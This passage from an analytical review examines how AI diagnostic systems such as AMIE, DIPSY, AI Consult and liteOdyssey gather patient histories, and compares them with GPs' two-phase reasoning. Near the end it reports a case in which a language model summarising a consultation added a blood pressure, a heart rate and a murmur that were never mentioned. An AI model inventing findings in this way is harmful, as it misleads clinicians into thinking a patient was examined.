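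The researchers compared each list with a reference list of all disorders the patient's answers left possible. Precision is the share of the model's candidates that were on the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the model was still considering. A model that narrows its list too early should have low recall. The question score is the share of a question's targets that helped separate the model's candidates or check a necessary feature of one of them, averaged across questions.

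These are the results with GPT 5.6 Terra playing the patient:

| | Precision | Recall | Question score | Average turns (limit 20) | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 8.4 | 76% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 15.1 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 7.3 | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 11.5 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 19.4 | 41% |

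The top three models came out in 2026. The two older models failed in different ways. Llama asked poorly aimed questions until it almost ran out of turns, whereas Qwen stopped sooner, with the least evidence for its conclusions.

Most of the models had lower recall than precision. Shin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models drop plausible disorders before they have the evidence to exclude them. That may be right, but the reference list keeps every disorder that remains possible, however unlikely, so a psychiatrist who concentrated on the three most likely explanations would also have low recall. Claude Sonnet 5 kept a narrower list than GPT 5.4, needed about half as many turns and was right slightly more often.

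Some evidence suggests that a broad start helps. Among interviews that ended in the correct diagnosis, those with higher recall in the first three turns tended to finish sooner. The estimated difference between an early list that covered every plausible disorder and one that covered none was 2.6 turns. But some patients may just have been easier to diagnose, which would make both a good early list and a short interview more likely.

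In 30% of Llama's interviews and 19% of Qwen's, the model collected enough evidence to support its diagnosis, but the diagnosis was wrong. Psychiatric disorders share many symptoms, so a model that asks only about its leading diagnosis can easily find support for it. The GP who got three "yes" answers about heart disease faced the same problem.

DIPSY gives a model almost no reason to ask open questions. If the patient program can't match a question to a particular item, it replies that it is unsure or has nothing to tell, so asking "Have you noticed anything else?" would waste a turn. The study measures how well models choose focused questions, but can't show whether they would benefit from an open phase. Neither DIPSY nor Li and colleagues' study included the strongest models available by the end of 2026, so their figures don't establish the limit of what AI can do.

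### AMIE with actors

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that Google announced in January 2024. It interviews patients by text chat. It learned partly by practising on simulated patients while another program criticised its side of the conversation (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*). The researchers filtered out practice conversations that didn't lead to the right diagnosis.

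They then compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in 159 scenarios. Actors played each patient twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, without knowing which was which. Specialists judged AMIE's lists of diagnoses more accurate than the doctors', whether they counted only the first diagnosis or the first ten.

To find out why, the researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' conversations and asked it for a diagnosis. It did about as well with these transcripts as with those of its own conversations. The doctors had apparently obtained the same useful information as AMIE, and AMIE had interpreted it better. The actors also said a similar number of words to AMIE and to the doctors. When the researchers cut the conversations short, both had usually obtained the information needed for an accurate list of possible diagnoses within the first ten turns.

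On this evidence, AMIE was as good as a doctor at gathering information and better at forming a differential, almost the reverse of the weakness that Rao and colleagues describe. But several features of the study favoured AMIE. The doctors were not used to text chat and couldn't see or hear the patient. AMIE also listed more diagnoses than the doctors, who named 5.4 on average. With the automated grader used for the transcript comparison, AMIE's advantage was significant only when at least the first four diagnoses were counted.

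Using actors as patients may also have hidden differences in how well AMIE and the doctors gathered information. An actor knows only what is in the scenario, so two competent interviewers will tend to learn the same facts. A real patient has many other details to report, such as the tired woman's neck pain, and one interviewer might uncover them while another doesn't. In separate tests with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient spoke poor English.

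Only ten of the 159 scenarios mainly involved patients with no worrying new diagnosis. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't reflect primary care, where much of the work is ruling disease out. During training, AMIE had to propose a diagnosis and a plan at the end of every practice conversation, so it had little chance to learn when to leave a symptom unexplained.

### AMIE with real patients

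Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested a newer version of AMIE between April and November 2025. It ran on the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients, then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* reports the results for 98 adults who talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent primary care appointment. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

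AMIE's conversation has five phases. It first asks for basic details and the main complaint. It then takes a history, choosing questions based on its current hypotheses and the information still missing. Next it tries to distinguish between the remaining diagnoses, and summarises the patient's account so that the patient can correct it. After that it presents possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor, and finally it answers questions. Throughout, it keeps an updated summary and a working differential. Hypotheses therefore influence the questions from the second phase onwards, as in the hypothetico-deductive model.

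Three doctors reviewed each patient's record eight weeks after the appointment to establish the final diagnosis. This diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and somewhere on its list in 90%. The researchers cut AMIE's list and the clinic doctor's to the same length, and other doctors compared them without knowing which was which. They rated the two lists equal in 67 cases, the clinic doctor's better in 18, and AMIE's better in 13.

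These are good results for a system that had no access to the medical record and couldn't examine anyone. They also suggest that language models can produce a useful differential from limited information. However, the 90% figure is probably somewhat too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the clinic doctor had often already read AMIE's list. If the list influenced the doctor's diagnosis, it also influenced the standard by which the researchers judged the list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these unconfirmed cases, though the difference wasn't significant.

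The clinic doctors' plans for tests and treatment were more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's. This may be because AMIE lacked information from the patient's record and the physical examination. A doctor with less information has reason to consider more possibilities and investigate more of them.

When AMIE's final top diagnosis was right, its working list was already more accurate after the first turn of the conversation and improved further as the patient answered. When its final top diagnosis was wrong, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the start. AMIE's stated confidence rose and its uncertainty fell by similar amounts in both groups.

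The paper compares this to premature closure in doctors. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because the researchers sorted the conversations by whether they had ended well. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a program that stopped asking questions when its uncertainty was low enough would stop just as readily with the wrong diagnosis. This is the same problem that arises when entropy is calculated over an incomplete list of diagnoses, and here it occurs in conversations with real patients.

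It is less clear how well AMIE elicited the whole story. Doctors who read the transcripts rated its questions about the main complaint very highly in 97 of 98 cases, but they couldn't see what patients had left out. The doctors who supervised the chats praised AMIE for steering unfocused stories back to key details. That saves time, but Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig would worry about what the patient was going to say before being redirected.

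The study accepted only patients with a single non-emergency complaint, and it excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Two people had to leave during the chat when it emerged that they wanted to discuss an excluded subject, not the complaint recorded when they booked. A program that had gone straight to questions about the recorded complaint could have missed the real reason for the visit. Other patients may also have had a concern that differed from their recorded complaint, but the study would have picked this up only if the concern was grounds for exclusion.

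### A questionnaire before an online visit

K Health, which makes software that questions patients before online appointments, funded a 2025 study of its own system. In the study, *Comparison of initial artificial intelligence (AI) and final physician recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues examined 461 visits to a virtual clinic run by the Cedars-Sinai health system in Los Angeles. Patients answered questions in a structured chat, and the program then suggested a diagnosis and treatment to the doctor. According to the AMIE clinic study, the program combined several machine-learning models with fixed rules, so it wasn't a conversational language model.

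Reviewing doctors rated the program's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the treating doctors' final decisions as optimal in 67%. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the program. The study also left out visits in which the program wasn't confident enough to recommend anything, and those visits are the most likely to reveal a failure to gather information.

The program was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, while the doctors adapted better when new information came up during the visit. This is a reason to doubt that one round of questions, however thorough, can complete the history. Patients may remember more or correct themselves when a doctor talks to them afterwards.

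### Checking a clinician's notes

With AI Consult, a tool used at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, the clinician conducts the whole conversation with the patient. Each time the clinician finishes a section of the electronic record, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, checks what they have written. A green signal means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one interrupts the clinician, who must read it before continuing.

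*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Several of the authors work for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, and others for Penda. Independent doctors who read a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

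The largest of these improvements was in history-taking, even though the tool never speaks to a patient. It can flag that a note about a cough omits its duration, and the clinician can then ask. But the reviewers judged the written record, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down rather than what they asked. The tool also can't flag a missing detail that no standard history would include, such as an old illness in another part of the body.

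In early testing, the tool raised too many red alerts about incomplete histories. The missing items were reasonable to ask for, but collecting them all would have changed the clinicians' practice too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

Patients whose clinician had the tool didn't clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of them said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

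*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a later randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who aren't doctors but provide much of Kenya's primary care. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, treatment had failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, which wasn't a significant difference either. Reviewers who didn't know which group a record came from again found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and better treatment plans in the AI group.

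With failure rates this low, each group had only about 100 treatment failures, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and a better diagnosis may mostly benefit a very few. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would have sent home if the tool hadn't alerted her. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Even a case this serious hardly changes an average over thousands of visits.

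A study from Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), suggests another explanation. Health workers at two clinics drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors at the clinics who had seen the same patients found little or no improvement. If the notes are incomplete, a revision can fit them better without being better for the patient. Reviews based on notes, including those in Kenya, may therefore overestimate how much the AI helps.

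### Chatbots without a clinician

Failures to gather information should be most common when no clinician is involved and patients have to decide what to tell a chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

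When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, and did no better at either task than people who didn't use them.

The models' medical knowledge can't explain such a large difference. Many users left important details out of their first message, and the models didn't always ask for them. The models also often mentioned a relevant condition that the user then left out of the final answer, perhaps because it appeared among several others. Better questions from the models would therefore solve only part of the problem.

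Participants were acting out a written case, so they may have described symptoms less well than real patients would. But they also had a page listing the relevant facts, which real patients don't have. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one that asked more questions before answering might do considerably better.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing the same role. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results were a poor guide to where people would go wrong. This is a problem for every study that relies on simulated patients, including DIPSY and most tests of the programs in the previous section. A simulated patient can withhold a fact until it is asked the right question, but real people also forget things, misunderstand questions and misjudge what is worth mentioning.

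## Should an automated system follow the same two phases?

A program that interviews patients could copy GPs by letting the patient talk without steering the conversation, by waiting until the patient has finished before listing possible diseases, or both. The reasons for letting the patient talk are much stronger than the reasons for delaying the list. A GP who has thought of a disease may find it hard not to ask about it, but a program can calculate a list from the patient's first sentence and choose its questions without using that list.

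### Reasons to copy doctors

Patients mention facts that no list anticipates, such as the tired woman's neck pain. Even a program that stored every cause of tiredness would need to let patients mention such facts without being asked.

An open start may also protect against a wrong early list of diagnoses, which can influence language models as well as people. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctor's diagnoses anchored the model's list, and some of the neurology models that Li and colleagues tested did worse after receiving their own first list. A program that lists three diagnoses after one sentence might therefore ask narrower questions for the rest of the interview, even if it could have considered many more diseases. Both results come from prepared cases, so they don't show how large the effect would be with a real patient.

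A visible order of phases can help a doctor find where a mistake arose. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that is unusually close to the two-phase model. In the first phase, it takes a broad history and updates a summary of the patient's story at each turn, without keeping a list of diseases. It moves to the second phase when it has enough information for an initial differential or reaches a turn limit. It then updates the differential at every turn and asks questions to separate the candidates. Finally, it summarises the conversation and invites the patient to add or correct anything.

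A doctor then reads g-AMIE's notes next to the full transcript, edits them and decides what to tell the patient. If an important fact is missing from the notes, the doctor can check whether g-AMIE asked about it and what the patient replied.

The same arrangement makes responsibility easier to share. g-AMIE isn't allowed to give patients a diagnosis or individual advice, so the doctor remains accountable for both, much as doctors already are when they supervise nurse practitioners. In 60 scenarios with actors, g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than two groups working under the same restriction, one of early-career doctors and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues think the study probably underestimates the clinicians because they don't normally work this way.

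The stop between taking the history and giving advice makes responsibility clear here, and would do so just as well if g-AMIE listed diseases from the first message. It is a good reason to copy how clinics divide up work, but it has little to do with the order of a doctor's thoughts.

In the opinion article *The Inefficacy of Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Healthcare*, Williams, Kabir and colleagues (2026) argue that AI can relieve the shortage of primary care only if it can carry out each stage of the clinician's work independently, from history and triage to diagnosis, treatment and notes. Even if they are right, a program could do all of this work without using a GP's methods.

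### Reasons to do something different

Doctors may work in two phases because of limits that a program doesn't share. According to *Transforming clinical reasoning*, working memory holds four or five items, which fade within 10 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. A doctor who compared every new fact with 20 diseases would soon lose track, whereas a program can compare it with hundreds. Language models lose the earliest part of a conversation once it exceeds the amount of text they can process at once, but an ordinary consultation is unlikely to be that long.

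Time is another such limit. Graham, Auger and colleagues, in *Towards safe clinical conversational artificial intelligence*, point out that visits of 10 to 15 minutes force doctors to compromise. They suggest that a conversation with a language model could span hours, stopping and starting to suit the patient. This is a reason to give an automated system a longer open phase than doctors can offer, rather than copy their timetable. A patient who remembered the neck pain that evening could go back and add it.

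A program can also listen and reason at the same time. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of AMIE that holds spoken consultations by video and runs three parts at once. One part talks to the patient and has to respond quickly. Another maintains the differential, a plan and a list of goals, such as finding out exactly when a chest pain began. The third analyses the audio and video for signs of illness and records them, so a dry cough in the first minute is still on record at the end.

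With this design, the program doesn't need an open phase to save effort. But the part that talks to the patient receives the current goals, so a hypothesis can influence its questions almost immediately. To let the patient speak freely first, the designers would have to withhold goals about particular diseases until the patient had finished.

A system that copies doctors would also copy their mistakes. A program trained to imitate the consultations filmed in Marburg would learn to interrupt patients early and rarely ask a second open question. One trained on GPs' notes would learn from records biased towards whatever fitted the final diagnosis.

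Finally, a program's stated steps may not show how it reached its answer. Graham and colleagues note that it is still unclear why a language model gives a particular output for a given input. A program could report that it was still taking a history when its questions already favoured one disease. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, AMIE's confidence rose in failed conversations as well as successful ones. The researchers concluded that showing doctors its reasoning was unlikely to improve their diagnoses, but the clinic's doctors never saw the reasoning, so this wasn't tested.

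A record of questions and answers is safer to rely on, because it doesn't depend on the program's account of itself. If AMIE never asked about medicines, a doctor can see that in the transcript. Phases therefore help much more when they limit what a program may do, as with g-AMIE's ban on giving advice, than when they are only headings in its explanation.

### A program taught an expert's workflow

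A recent study of rare diseases comes closest to testing imitation directly. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, turned an expert's way of working into written instructions for a language model. The resulting program, liteOdyssey, receives a description of the patient's features and works through eight phases:

1. It forms a first impression from the most specific features.
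2. It looks for genes that could explain the features.
3. It sorts these genes by how good the evidence is that they cause disease.
4. It builds a case for and against each candidate disease.
5. It assesses its confidence.
6. If confidence is low or some features remain unexplained, it searches for recently described or poorly indexed diseases.
7. It compares the leading candidate with rarer diseases that match the patient's features more specifically.
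8. It ranks the diagnoses.

The program can return to an earlier phase when new evidence changes the differential.

The instructions went through 42 rounds of testing during development, 17 of which led to changes. In each round, GPT-5.4 followed the instructions on 50 practice cases, and a second model traced each failure to a particular phase and rule and proposed a correction. Clinicians accepted a correction only if it was medically sound and didn't make results worse on the practice cases.

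On 1,243 published cases covering 722 rare diseases, liteOdyssey ranked the right disease first 59.3% of the time. The same model did so 26.5% of the time without the instructions or any outside sources. Nguyen and colleagues also added the components one at a time. The next table gives the share of cases with the right disease ranked first at each step, using a slightly stricter rule for what counts as a match.

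| What GPT-5.4 had to work with | LIRICAL collection (370 cases) | Diseases missing from a standard catalogue (150 cases) | Other published cases (573) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's features | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| A better general prompt as well | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| Public medical databases as well | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| The full instructions and specialised tools | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

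The full instructions clearly helped, but the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from following the expert's steps, because the last row adds the workflow and the specialised tools together. No row tests the expert's workflow before the 17 rounds of changes, so some of the gain may come from correcting the expert. In the largest group of cases, access to databases accounted for most of the improvement.

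The gain was much smaller in real patients. Nguyen and colleagues tested an adapted version on 515 people from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for patients who remain undiagnosed after ordinary investigations. The right disease came first in 20.4% of cases with liteOdyssey and 16.7% without it, a difference of about 19 patients. Doctors who scored a sample of the answers without knowing their source also preferred liteOdyssey's, so the improvement is probably real.

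Little of this transfers directly to a GP's patients. Every case began with features that somebody had gathered, so the study didn't test an open phase. Every patient also had a disease to find, whereas many people leave their GP with a symptom but no diagnosed disease. Searching databases matters most for diseases that the model has little information about, and a general-purpose model already has a lot of information about coughs and back pain.

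The seventh phase, comparing the leading diagnosis with rarer ones, could even do harm. It makes sense for patients in whom other doctors have already ruled out the common diagnoses. But a program that did it for every headache in general practice would keep suggesting diseases that almost none of the patients have.

The method of development is more promising. A clinic could write down its workflow for common complaints, trace each failure to a step and let its doctors approve the corrections. The clinic would need practice cases, including some where the right answer is to do nothing.

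### What a text conversation leaves out

A GP learns a lot without asking questions. The Welsh GPs who saw children with meningococcal disease reacted to an odd cry or a mother's tears, and neither would appear in a typed chat unless someone thought to mention it.

Sound and video can supply some of this. In the study by Nagda and colleagues, AMIE and ten primary care doctors each consulted by video on 100 scenarios with actors. AMIE could guide the actor through simple examinations, such as holding out both arms to see whether one drifts. Other doctors rated AMIE at least as good as the ten doctors at observation, examination, history-taking and diagnosis. The actors preferred the doctors for building rapport, even though the doctors had to keep their cameras off.

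But AMIE still had trouble with precise locations on the body, rapid movements and subtle signs of emotion, and subtle signs had alarmed the Welsh GPs. The study also left out children, skin complaints and intimate examinations, and actors can't portray every sign of disease.

Seeing and hearing the patient doesn't guarantee a thorough history, either. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) describes another audio-visual system, which scored 73% for its differential, compared with 84% for doctors. The difference is uncertain because each had only 30 consultations. One of the system's largest shortfalls was in asking about past illnesses and symptoms elsewhere in the body, which is where the tired woman's clue was.

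A program that can't examine the patient should at least leave the examination findings blank. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a language model rephrasing a transcript about breathlessness and leg swelling added a blood pressure, a heart rate and a heart murmur that nobody had mentioned. A GP who received such a summary could easily assume that somebody had examined the patient.

A doctor's knowledge of a patient over many years is harder to replace. The version of AMIE in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) keeps a record of past and current conversations, and follows different instructions for first visits and follow-ups. That gives it some continuity, but its record of patients is limited to what they have told it. The record wouldn't show that a mother of three usually copes well unless the system had spoken to her on ordinary days.

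This kind of record would also let a program use waiting as a test. One of the 100 people who completed a chat in the AMIE clinic study no longer had symptoms by the time of the appointment. A program could agree with such a patient on a date to check how they are, and arrange an earlier visit if they get worse. It might do this more reliably than a busy practice, though a doctor would still have to decide whether waiting was safe.

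### Long lists and needless tests

A program with no memory limit could do harm in the opposite way, by testing for too many rare diseases. Suppose it tests every patient with a certain complaint for 20 serious diseases, each of which has a probability of 0.3%. Each disease has a separate test, which never misses the disease but gives a false alarm in 5% of people without it. Among 1,000 patients, about 60 would have one of the diseases, and about 600 of the other 940 would have at least one false alarm.

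Now suppose the program first asks one question about each disease and orders the test only after a "yes". Of the people with the disease, 60% answer "yes", as do 2% of those without it. If the errors are independent, only about 19 healthy patients get a false alarm, but the program misses 24 of the 60 sick patients.

The long list is the same in both versions, and nearly all the harm comes from testing for everything on it. A program can therefore consider many diseases with little harm, provided that it needs more evidence to order a test than to ask a question. The 24 missed patients are a reason to keep the opening question and the follow-up date, since either might reveal what the fixed questions didn't.

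AMIE's plans in the clinic study were less cost-effective than the doctors' plans, which suggests that this risk is real. There is less evidence that AMIE alarms patients. Doctors who supervised the chats worried that it might encourage health anxiety or produce very broad lists in complex cases, but they were describing possible problems. Some of the clinic's doctors thought patients were less anxious after using it. These patients had volunteered to talk to an AI and had a doctor's appointment within days, so people using a chatbot alone at night might react differently. A cautious program would show its full list to the doctor, who would decide what the patient needs to hear.

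### Five design choices

These arguments favour a program that listens patiently, as a good GP does, and uses a computer's ability to calculate. The table gives five ways to build one. "Inferred" means that the choice follows from other evidence but has not been tested directly.

| Design choice | What the program would do | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| An uninterrupted opening question | Ask about no particular disease until the patient has nothing to add | Inferred |
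| A place for unlisted explanations | Record findings that no disease on the list explains | Inferred; tests of an "Other" label gave mixed results |
| An explicit rule for starting to test | Start focused questions when the patient has finished, and order tests only above a set probability | Inferred; a test of a checklist rule showed no clear benefit |
| A way to reopen the search | Return to open questions after a surprise, a negative test or a failure to improve | Tested only as part of larger programs |
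| Separate scoring of each phase | Measure the history, the list and the final answer separately | Tested as a way to locate errors; inferred as a way to improve care |

The opening question takes the least effort of the five, and the Marburg recordings suggest that patients reveal a lot while they lead the conversation. One open question won't be enough for people who don't know what is relevant, such as many of the chatbot users in the British experiment. The program should therefore ask more than once whether there is anything else, and let the patient correct its summary at the end, as g-AMIE does.

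It also needs an exception for emergencies. A running list of possible diseases kept in the background is useful here, because it can prompt the program to interrupt someone who is describing a heart attack.

One way to allow for unlisted explanations is to add an entry called "Other". In *Think Like a Doctor*, that entry usually caught the missing diseases but made diagnosis of the listed ones much less accurate. A record of unexplained findings would avoid this trade-off because it doesn't have to lower the probability of any disease. Similarly, unexplained features trigger a wider search in liteOdyssey's sixth phase, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test that phase separately.

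Existing programs use different rules for when to start testing. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), AMIE moves on when it judges that it has met the aims of the current phase. This rule relies on the program's own judgment that it has enough information, and AMIE's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter rule in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*. Their program had to ask about eight features of the main symptom, such as its onset, location and severity, before it could give a diagnosis. The rule raised the average number of features it asked about from 2.4 to 6.4. The average stayed below eight because some interviews reached the 15-turn limit first.

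The rule didn't improve diagnoses in 150 simulated cases. Accuracy was 38.0% without it and 32.7% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the program also produced five separate sets of diagnoses, accuracy rose to 49.3%, but an answer then counted as right if any of the five sets contained the disease. Srivastava and colleagues didn't test five sets without the rule, so the rise isn't evidence that the rule helped.

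The experiment shows why a completed checklist should not be mistaken for an open phase. All eight questions are about a symptom the patient has already mentioned, and the program ticked off each feature as soon as it had asked about it, whatever the patient replied. A better rule for ending the open phase would probably depend on whether the patient has anything more to add, but that needs to be tested separately.

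An example shows the value of reopening the search. *A Perspective from a Case Conference on Comparing the Diagnostic Process* (Harada, Shimizu and colleagues, 2020) describes a 71-year-old man who could drink but couldn't eat solid food. An experienced doctor first suspected a disease of the gullet or a mass in the chest. When scans made both unlikely, he went back over the history, noticed that the man was breathing only nine times a minute and had symptoms in several organs, and put a hormone deficiency at the top of his list. The cause was a failing pituitary gland.

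Isabel, a program that lists possible diagnoses, missed the correct one when doctors in the audience entered four keywords, including "dysphagia" (difficulty swallowing). When they left that word out, hormone disorders, the correct category, appeared on the list. Isabel had no way to check the keywords it was given. This is one unusual case involving an older kind of program, but a language model could make the same mistake if it never went back to check an early answer.

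A program that can reopen its search for a diagnosis needs rules for when to do so and when to stop. The smallest model that Nguyen and colleagues tested sometimes looped without finishing. In general practice, sensible reasons to reopen the search would be an unexplained finding, a test that rules out the leading diagnosis, or a patient who is no better on the agreed date. If a second search finds nothing, the program should hand the patient over to a doctor.

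Scoring the two phases separately has the best support as a research method. It showed that AMIE's advantage over doctors was in interpreting answers and that the neurology models' main weakness was in ordering tests. A final accuracy figure would not have shown either. To score the open phase, a developer would also need to know what the patient could have said. One way is to have a doctor interview the same patient afterwards and count the relevant facts the program missed and the unnecessary tests it ordered.
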